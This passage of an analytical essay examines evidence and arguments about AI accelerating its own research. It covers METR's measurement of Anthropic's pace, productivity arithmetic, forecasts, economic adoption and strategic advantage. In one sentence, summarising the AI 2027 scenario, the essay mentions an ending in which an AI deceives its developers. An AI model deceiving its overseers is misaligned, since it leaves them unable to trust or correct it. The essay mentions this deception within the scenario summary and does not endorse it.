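His second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Each billion dollars of research yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chip researchers' productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, although chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years. But the chip example also supports the case for acceleration. At that rate, capacity doubled about 21 times in 43 years, while research effort rose 18-fold, which is only about four doublings. That gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold for acceleration.

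Progress could still slow sharply if it came to depend on new kinds of ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI system to classify 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a truly invented component. They also found none in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. But the human experts' submissions contained none either, so the problems may not have required any. A race brings funding for more attempts, though rivals under pressure may prefer small, safe improvements.

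The arithmetic above also applies to the third objection, bottlenecks. The fourth is that physical limits end all rapid growth. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Competition can bring in more money for factories. Both limits also apply to hardware, and an explosion driven by software could use existing chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times as efficient before it reached its own limits. That wide range reflects how little anyone knows about the limits of software, but even the lower end leaves room for an enormous change.

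Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential growth in compute has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and similar tasks. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold in 50 years, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. The strength of this argument depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, each additional 400 rating points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Growth models based on the number of AI researchers also avoid the problem, unless having more researchers cannot make up for a lack of exceptional talent.

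### How a bottleneck would show up in data

If a bottleneck is holding AI research back, laboratories should produce much more research without capability improving any faster. For example, AI might write ten times as much code and propose ten times as many experiments, while models improved by the same amount each year as before. Any comparison of research output with capability has to allow for delay, since an idea found today may not appear in a model until after the next training run.

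*TasteVal* shows a small version of this pattern. The models' compute efficiency improved much faster after December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' kept doubling about every 15 months. Reaching a given result sooner evidently did not help the models get much further in the time left, perhaps because the later improvements on each problem were harder to find.

Spending data could help identify the cause. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking compute as a share of research spending, but that share should rise as AI replaces staff whether or not there is a bottleneck, because AI researchers also run on chips. Separating the compute that runs AI researchers from the compute that runs their experiments would be more useful. As AI researchers become cheaper to run, a growing share of the budget should go to experiments if the two are complements, and to AI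 researchers if they are substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues count this breakdown among the biggest unknowns that companies could resolve.

A shortage of compute and a shortage of good ideas can be hard to tell apart from outside, because both mean more work for the same progress. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover. If researchers with larger budgets make much faster progress, compute is the bottleneck, and a race to build data centres would ease it.

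## Checking the models against measurements and forecasts

Until late 2026, outsiders could check these models only against public test scores and what the companies chose to disclose. On 5 November, METR published a measurement from inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its AI systems about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason. The speedup could be the start of an intelligence explosion or a one-time increase.

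### How METR measured Anthropic's pace

Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and forecasts of a future model's results. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It therefore relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

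The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Adding recent unreleased models raised this estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR could place them on the same timeline as public models by using the day most employees got access. Without them, one could argue that Claude Mythos had brought a single jump and that progress had otherwise been steady, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A lasting change of pace looked more likely once they were included.

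The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it leaves out much of the uncertainty in the estimate. When METR varied its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

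METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

News coverage left out some of these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The measurement covers tasks with clear answers, and it's uncertain how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

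### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

This guess is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one of them said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, so AI may have sustained the acceleration without starting it.

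AI was mostly helping people rather than replacing them. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip certain experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence so far that shortages of compute or ideas will not stop the process soon. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is.

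### Redactions and earlier reports

The other redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and measures of intermediate steps in Anthropic's research. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic's fear of helping its competitors therefore limited what the public could learn about the speed of the race.

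Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between improving capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

METR also reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports, the second as part of this assessment. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could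 greatly accelerate AI research before automating all of it.

In its public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

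### Anthropic's threshold

The factor of two comes from Anthropic's safety policy, which defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out its two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
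2. AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In a securities filing at the start of November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already met the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

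Anthropic's statement is therefore partly a forecast. METR's estimate does not settle whether the company had met the threshold on observed progress alone. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate, but METR compared the recent pace with the average for the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. If the fastest sustained rate was 1.2 times that average (an invented figure), a pace of 1.9 times the average would be only about 1.6 times the fastest rate.

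### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) examined what this implies for research, in an analysis with which some colleagues at METR disagree. Researchers also plan experiments, interpret results and talk to each other, and AI may do much less to speed up that work. The simplest version of Kwa's calculation is:

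researcher speed-up = (increase in code)^(share of time spent on coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time on coding, an eightfold increase in code makes them about 2.8 times as fast (8^0.5). Research as a whole speeds up less, because it also needs compute. With the weight of 0.55 for labour that Tadepalli used, research becomes about 1.8 times as fast (2.83^0.55). To double the pace of research, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as fast.

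Kwa finds that the result hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less of their time on it. To have produced eight times as much code, they must then be writing it much faster (23 times as fast in one of Kwa's examples), which leaves more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, so AI needs to have made each hour of coding only 4.2 times as productive. The overall gain for a researcher is 2.75-fold in the first case and 3.07-fold in the second.

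The value of the extra code matters more. In an early-2025 METR trial, software developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, which is the middle of that range, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. After also allowing for AI helping more with unimportant code, Kwa estimates a researcher speed-up of only 1.84 to 2.08 times.

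People also write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks. Some researchers may spend more time on coding because AI has made it fun.

Suppose AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains is worthless. The eightfold increase in code would then be a 2.7-fold increase in useful code, which would make researchers 1.6 times as fast and research about 1.3 times as fast. Kwa considers deductions that large unlikely and estimates that coding agents make researchers about 2.5 times as fast.

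### Working backwards from a doubled pace

Cotra calculates in the opposite direction, using the pace of progress to infer how much AI must be helping researchers. Training compute accounts for part of that progress, so if only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. They would have to improve three times as fast if compute used to provide half the progress, and 2.5 times as fast if it provided a third.

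If labour and compute for experiments are equally important in finding better methods, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for some uncertainty in the earlier steps, Cotra estimates that AI must make researchers four to nine times as fast. The required speed-up may be about ten times by now, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

This is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls in October, when they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But METR treated the polls, which staff answered with emoji, as very loose evidence. In its earlier trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down by about 20 per cent.

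Part of the large gap between Cotra's ten and Kwa's 2.5 could be real, because Kwa used figures from the spring and assumed no help with work other than coding. The gap could also arise because the pace has not doubled. If the true figure is METR's 1.4, Cotra's first two steps imply that researchers are only about 2.6 to 3.2 times as fast, which is close to Kwa's estimate. That comparison leaves out the rising difficulty of new ideas, but it shows that a modest change in the estimated pace can determine whether AI appears to be a useful tool or one that has transformed every researcher's work.

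### One speed-up or a continuing one

METR's 1.9 compares the pace in one period with the pace in another, so by itself it cannot show whether the pace is still rising. Suppose a laboratory's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20. If they gain 20 again next year, the pace will have doubled once and then stopped rising. In an intelligence explosion, they would gain perhaps 40, then 80.

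A pace that stayed doubled would still be significant, because the growth equation implies that a one-off gain should fade, so AI's help would have to keep growing to hold the new pace. Suppose better methods had been tripling efficiency every year, and AI then doubled the pace in a single step. With the β of 0.8 from the earlier low-return example, the pace would fall to about 1.3 times the old one after a year and 1.1 times after two. With a β of 0.4, it would fall to 1.5 times and then 1.3 times.

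Anthropic's faster progress has now lasted about a year, which suggests that AI's help did grow. But an average pace of 1.9 is consistent with either a rise from 1.3 to 2.5 or a fall from 2.5 to 1.3. METR believes that AI became a more important cause during the year, but AI could have replaced other causes while the total stayed the same. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though the data do not yet show that it compounds.

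A better test is to fit curves of different shapes to part of the data and see which best predicts the rest. Epoch AI did this in its April study, comparing a straight line with several alternatives, including a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. This method guards against choosing a dramatic curve only because it is flexible enough to fit past results, but it cannot rule out a bottleneck that has not yet appeared.

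The growth rate of a total can also rise when the growth rates of its parts do not. Todd finds that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's.

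Models may become harder to measure as they improve. Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on more and more tests, so those tests can show less of any further improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

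### From a survey to a scenario

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some respondents about a version of the intelligence-explosion argument. It holds that if AI does nearly all research and development, technology will improve faster, including AI itself, and that within five years this feedback loop will make technological progress more than ten times as fast. A small majority of those asked thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct.

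The answers are opinions about a mechanism, since the question did not ask when AI would take over research. They are now mainly of historical interest because the respondents had not seen reasoning models or today's coding agents. But they show that the idea had considerable support among researchers before laboratories had any internal measurements to publish.

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, is a month-by-month scenario that connects the race to the take-off more explicitly than most forecasts do. In early 2027, a fictional American company builds AI that can do all of its coding. That AI speeds up the research, and superintelligence exists by the end of the year. A Chinese competitor is close behind. In one of the two endings, the Americans fear losing their lead, so they continue despite signs that their AI is deceiving them.

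AI 2027 treated 2027 as roughly the most likely year for its main events, though some of its authors expected them later. At the end of 2025, their organisation published a new forecasting tool, the AI Futures Model. It put full automation of coding several years later than their previous model had. A major reason was that they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. In spring 2026 they moved their dates earlier again.

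The AI Futures Model first extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, to estimate when AI could replace a company's whole coding staff. It then estimates how long AI would take to match the best researchers at choosing which experiments to run. Finally, it simulates the feedback loop from automated research to superintelligence, with limited compute for experiments.

METR's finding suggests that AI was already speeding up research a good deal before it could do all the coding, which counts against the main reason for the later dates. Mowshowitz notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and says METR's result puts the world several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

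*AI 2027* describes the speed of algorithmic progress, while METR estimated the speed of overall progress, so the two figures can't be compared directly. In the scenario, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by late 2026 and triples it in January 2027. If better methods have doubled the speed of overall progress at Anthropic, then by Cotra's calculation methods are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, a few months ahead of the scenario. If the overall figure is 1.4, methods are improving only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, slightly behind it. Neither result is much evidence about the later chapters, which depend on returns to research and bottlenecks that nobody has yet measured at that scale.

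### Comparing forecasts of different events

Three individual forecasts from November 2026 seem to disagree sharply. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally gave "minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least the better part of a decade, but announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Ege Erdil, who led the study of returns to research in chess software, was more doubtful in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

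| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50 per cent by 2047 |
| 2023 survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50 per cent by 2116 |
| Legg | AI can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do | 65 per cent before 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | within a couple of years |
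| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | about 20 per cent before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | median of 2040 |

Legg's 65 per cent and Erdil's 20 per cent are compatible because they refer to different events. Legg's forecast is for a system that can do what people typically do, which may still be far from outperforming every expert. Erdil's requires a system that does outperform every expert and that is produced by an intelligence explosion.

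Patel and Erdil disagree by less than the dates 2030 and 2040 suggest. AI could match the best experts in every field years before the economy was fully automated, because companies would still have to adopt it and replace a great deal of physical work. The closest comparison is between Patel's expectation for 2030 and Erdil's 20 per cent chance before 2029, but Patel's forecast allows at least a year more and does not require an explosion.

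The survey shows how much the wording of a question can affect a forecast. Its two events sound almost the same, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, yet their median dates are 69 years apart. Someone could make AI researchers look confident or sceptical by quoting only one of the dates.

### Treating a scenario as a probability

A scenario describes one way events might go, and its writers can consider a year the most likely one for an event while still thinking the event will probably not happen that year. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029, 8 per cent in 2030 and smaller chances in every later year. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80 per cent chance that superintelligence does not arrive then. The median is 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50 per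 cent.

If superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2027, that alone will not show that the reasoning in *AI 2027* was bad. Even if several early chapters prove accurate, each later step can still fail, so early accuracy does not by itself make the ending probable. A scenario is useful for asking what would have to happen and in what order, for example whether governments would notice a take-off in time to react.

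When Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates back, they changed their estimates of when an intelligence explosion might begin and how fast AI would speed up research before then. They kept the feedback loop in the model, so the later dates don't mean that they abandoned the idea of an intelligence explosion.

### Relying on interested companies

Almost all of the evidence about acceleration inside laboratories comes from companies that could benefit from reporting it. Anthropic made its November filings to prepare for a sale of shares on 19 November, and investors might pay more for a company that expects its progress to double. But false statements in securities filings can lead to lawsuits, so these filings are better evidence than an interview or a blog post.

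A high figure may help Anthropic attract investors, but it may also invite regulation and show that the company has reached one of its own danger thresholds. In August, Anthropic's public wording was more reassuring than its private estimate. Reducing every company figure to correct for self-interest would therefore be a mistake.

Individual forecasters have interests too. Legg works for a company trying to build AGI, and Erdil co-founded a start-up that aims to automate work. Both also know more about the technology than most of their critics do. Their forecasts are easier to judge when they come with reasons others can check, such as Erdil's published estimates of returns to research.

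METR is more independent, and its work is the best check available, but it had to use Anthropic's data and accept Anthropic's redactions. Similar assessments of OpenAI and Google DeepMind would help show whether the speed-up extends beyond one company. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see the full report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic's evidence. Lawmakers could then examine the redacted material without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

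## From faster AI research to a transformed economy and decisive power

METR's estimate is about how fast one company improves its models. Even if that pace rose tenfold, a hospital would still have to buy the software, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators, and an army would need factories to build what its AI designed. These slower steps affect how soon a take-off would change the world and how much power the leader would get from it.

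### Software, chips and factories

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development.

| Loop | What AI improves | What the loop needs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and training methods | Chips the laboratory already has, and time for training runs |
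| Chip technology | Chip designs and ways of making them | Factories that can make the new designs, often with new equipment |
| Chip production | The number of chips | New factories, data centres and power stations, and people or robots to build them |

The software loop could complete a cycle within months, and outsiders might not notice because it requires no construction. The other two loops are slower. Sytsma (2026) estimates in the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage* that building a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years and building a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years.

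A slow loop can still be powerful. The figures on chip research that Thorstad cites imply an r of about 5, well above most estimates for software, so if AI took over this research, returns might diminish less than in software. Chip production can also grow without new ideas, since two factories can make twice as many chips as one. If mines, power stations, robots and chip factories could together build a complete copy of themselves in five years without human labour, this industrial base would grow by about 15 per cent a year. If the copy took one year, it would double annually.

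### A century of progress in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their cautious version of the argument assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI does not set off a software explosion:

1. At some point, AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers together.
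2. From then on, AI's contribution grows about fivefold a year, because the software gets cheaper to run and companies keep adding chips. Over ten years that is a ten-million-fold increase.
3. A century of progress in a decade requires roughly a thousandfold increase in research effort, after allowing for duplicated work and for ideas that get harder to find.
4. Slow experiments and scarce equipment might raise the requirement another tenfold, to ten-thousandfold.
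5. The expected increase is still a thousand times larger than that.

The fourth step is the weakest, because the tenfold allowance is a guess. If experiments and thinking are complements, in the sense used earlier for compute, a shortage of experiments would cap the gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI would design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They add that the pace of progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug trials took as long as ever. Gains in the fast fields may be enough to bring the average up to a century of progress. But weapons also depend on progress in slower fields, so those fields matter more for the economy and the balance of power than the average suggests.

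Human decisions would not speed up to match the pace of events. If events had moved ten times as fast in the twentieth century, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an "industrial explosion", in which robots build more robots and factories, and output doubles every few years or even months. They say today's general-purpose robots are about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person, but expect costs to fall as production grows, as they did for solar panels. The price of solar power fell about 200-fold while installed capacity rose about 100,000-fold, or about 27 per cent for each doubling of capacity. If robots followed the same curve, the price of a $50,000 robot would fall to $5,000 after about seven doublings, or roughly a 150-fold increase in the total number ever built. People would have to build many of those robots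 before robots could take over the manufacturing.

### How fast people adopt new technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that AI's capabilities determine how fast it transforms the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products, and argue that adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change. Their main historical comparison is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they just swapped a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and production lines around electric power.

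A rough calculation shows how much the speed of adoption matters. Suppose AI doubles the output of any firm that fully adopts it, and that 10 per cent of the economy has done so. Sytsma notes that smartphones went from 10 to 50 per cent adoption in four years. At that pace, AI would add about 8 per cent a year to economic growth, several times the usual growth rate of a rich country. If the same technology took twenty years to spread that far, it would add about 1.6 per cent a year, a welcome gain but not a historic change.

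AI adoption looks uneven so far. Fortune (2026) reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson has found "a small cohort of power users" who use AI agents to finish in hours what used to take weeks, while many businesses still use AI very little.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for hospitals, courts and factories, where mistakes can have serious consequences and many people have to agree to a change. It applies less well to AI research itself, because a laboratory can adopt its own model the day it is ready. A government that fears a rival might also push AI into its armed forces or cyber agencies much faster than the market would. AI could eventually do some of the work of adoption, such as rewriting old software and training staff, though it could not make a regulator or a union agree.

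### Nordhaus's tests

If AI were about to transform the economy, signs of this should start to appear in economic statistics. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, identified which signs to look for. Here, "singularity" means a period of rapid but finite growth driven by automation.

In the model behind the tests, computers and other information capital can replace labour fairly easily (the elasticity of substitution is 1.25), and capital becomes 10 per cent more productive every year. When capital earns 30 per cent of all income, that improvement adds about 3 per cent a year to output. As firms replace workers with machines, capital's share rises. Once it reaches 60 per cent, the same improvement adds about 6 per cent a year, so growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

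This gives several testable predictions. Productivity growth should rise, capital should take a growing share of income, the stock of capital should grow faster than output, and information technology should make up more of that capital. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, the data contradicted four of Nordhaus's six predictions. Productivity growth was slowing, and the capital stock was not rising rapidly relative to output. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* notes that capital's share of American income was rising only modestly. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which *Are we approaching the singularity?* takes to mean not before 2100.

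Those data predate today's AI, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates the indicators with new figures. Newer productivity figures are disputed. Brynjolfsson reads the American data for 2025 as the start of an AI-driven revival. An Economist analysis, published in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, estimates that productivity grew about 1.9 per cent that year, just below the long-run average of 2 per cent.

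The race itself could distort the tests. The Nightly also cites the economist Jason Furman, who attributes roughly nine-tenths of American growth in early 2025 to investment in data centres and similar equipment. Such spending raises the amount of information capital whether or not the machines replace much labour, so an investment boom could turn two of the indicators positive. Productivity growth is harder to inflate this way. But all the tests measure the whole economy, so they are better at detecting an economic transformation that has begun than at warning of one. A software explosion inside one laboratory could be well advanced before any of them moved.

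### How acceleration widens a lead

A state can gain an advantage over a rival before its whole economy changes. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and both improve at the same steady pace. The leader then starts using AI that quadruples its pace, and the follower does the same six months later. The table shows progress in months at the old pace.

| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader's further progress | Follower's further progress | Gap |
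|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 18 |
| 6 | 24 | 6 | 24 |
| 12 | 48 | 30 | 24 |

The follower is never more than six months behind, but the gap grows to the equivalent of 24 months of progress at the old pace. It would keep growing if the leader kept accelerating. If progress slowed to the old pace because the technology had reached a ceiling, the gap would shrink back to six months of progress. A lead gained this way may therefore be temporary, and its importance depends on what the leader can do with it while it lasts.

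Sytsma models whether an economic lead would last by simulating two blocs that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use generates experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Imitation and the spread of knowledge narrow the gap. In about half of 4,000 runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. About 96 per cent of those runs included a lead in AI quality that widened by itself, as in an intelligence explosion. The others came from reinvested income and wider use, so an explosion is not strictly necessary.

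The figure of one half depends on the model's assumptions and is not a probability. Sytsma drew the strength of the self-widening effect evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs began with a positive effect. The model also assumes that AI can replace all human labour and that nobody loses control of it.

The results for late intervention are more informative because they compare cases within the model. When the follower responded only after the leader had become five times as rich, strong measures against the leader's technology and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 12 per cent of the explosion cases and 93 per cent of the others. A rival has much less time to react to a software explosion than to wealth built up through factories and sales.

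### The case for a decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would provide one, and uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had time to dig in. The American-led coalition, with equipment perhaps 20 to 30 years more advanced, beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

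If AI compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of progress at today's pace. Aschenbrenner thinks that in a very fast take-off a lead of a few months might be decisive, because superhuman hacking could disable much of an enemy's armed forces before anyone built new weapons.

He also expects the advantage to overcome nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained.

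The Gulf War comparison has two weaknesses. The coalition had spent years manufacturing its equipment and training people to use it, so it had much more than a lead in research. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Even with the same equipment, the coalition would have been far more reluctant to invade a country that could destroy some of its cities.

### Fearon's case that deterrence would survive

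James Fearon, a political scientist, argues the opposite in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat an enemy's army to threaten its whole population. A nuclear state can destroy cities without winning a battle, so the size of its economy and army matters much less. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. It would keep that protection even if AI made a rival's economy enormous.

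To overcome nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon doubts both. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, bombers, trucks and hidden stores almost simultaneously, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. If 1,000 steps all had to work and each was 99.9 per cent reliable (invented figures), the strike would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. Each step would have to be 99.999 per cent reliable to give the strike a 99 per cent chance of success. Attackers could improve the odds by sending spare weapons against each target, but they could not be sure that they knew about every target.

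The defender can also make the task harder. It can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose its forces' positions at random. No intelligence can predict a random choice without access to the result. Russia has been developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defences. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country in advance. Fearon concedes that AI capable of controlling people's minds would defeat these precautions, but he considers such AI fanciful.

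Aschenbrenner's best reply is that governments often take a decade or more to build a new submarine or command system, so a leader whose technology advanced by ten years every year might strike before the defender had adapted. Fearon accepts that such delays matter in conventional war, where an AI-equipped China might, for example, disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But the leader would also have to manufacture and deploy its new weapons, and a defender only a year or so behind would have some AI help of its own. Nuclear deterrence would probably survive an industrial take-off that lasted many years. It is less certain to survive a very fast one, though even then the attacker would risk losing its cities if its untested plan failed.

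The argument applies to fewer states than it may seem to. Fearon expects AI to help whoever adopts it first to seize territory from countries without nuclear weapons, which are the majority, or to take disputed land that a nuclear state would not risk annihilation to keep. Leaders may also overestimate the chance of an imminent first strike and act on that belief, for instance by trying to sabotage a rival's AI programme. Fearon worries more about AI helping small groups to make biological weapons or spread distrust than about one state defeating another.

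### Leads that rivals can steal

A spy can carry off a model's weights on a few drives, whereas a factory takes years to copy. Aschenbrenner expects American laboratories to lose their lead through such theft unless they greatly improve their security. A rival that stole an automated AI researcher could begin its own intelligence explosion, and might overtake the leader if it took fewer precautions. In the table above, a theft in the sixth month would immediately close a gap equivalent to 24 months of earlier progress.

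The thief would still need chips. Dan Wang estimates that China has about a seventh of America's computing capacity. If both sides put the same fraction of their capacity into research and λ is 0.6, as in the earlier examples, identical software would improve about a third as fast in China. The gap would open again, and the thief would have to keep stealing. Theft therefore makes a decisive lead in software hard to hold, but it threatens a lead in computing power much less.

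### Which state would gain

*Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Washington research institute CNAS, offers a framework for how the United States or China could become stronger or weaker as AGI develops. Earlier technologies suggest that a country could build AGI first and still fall behind.

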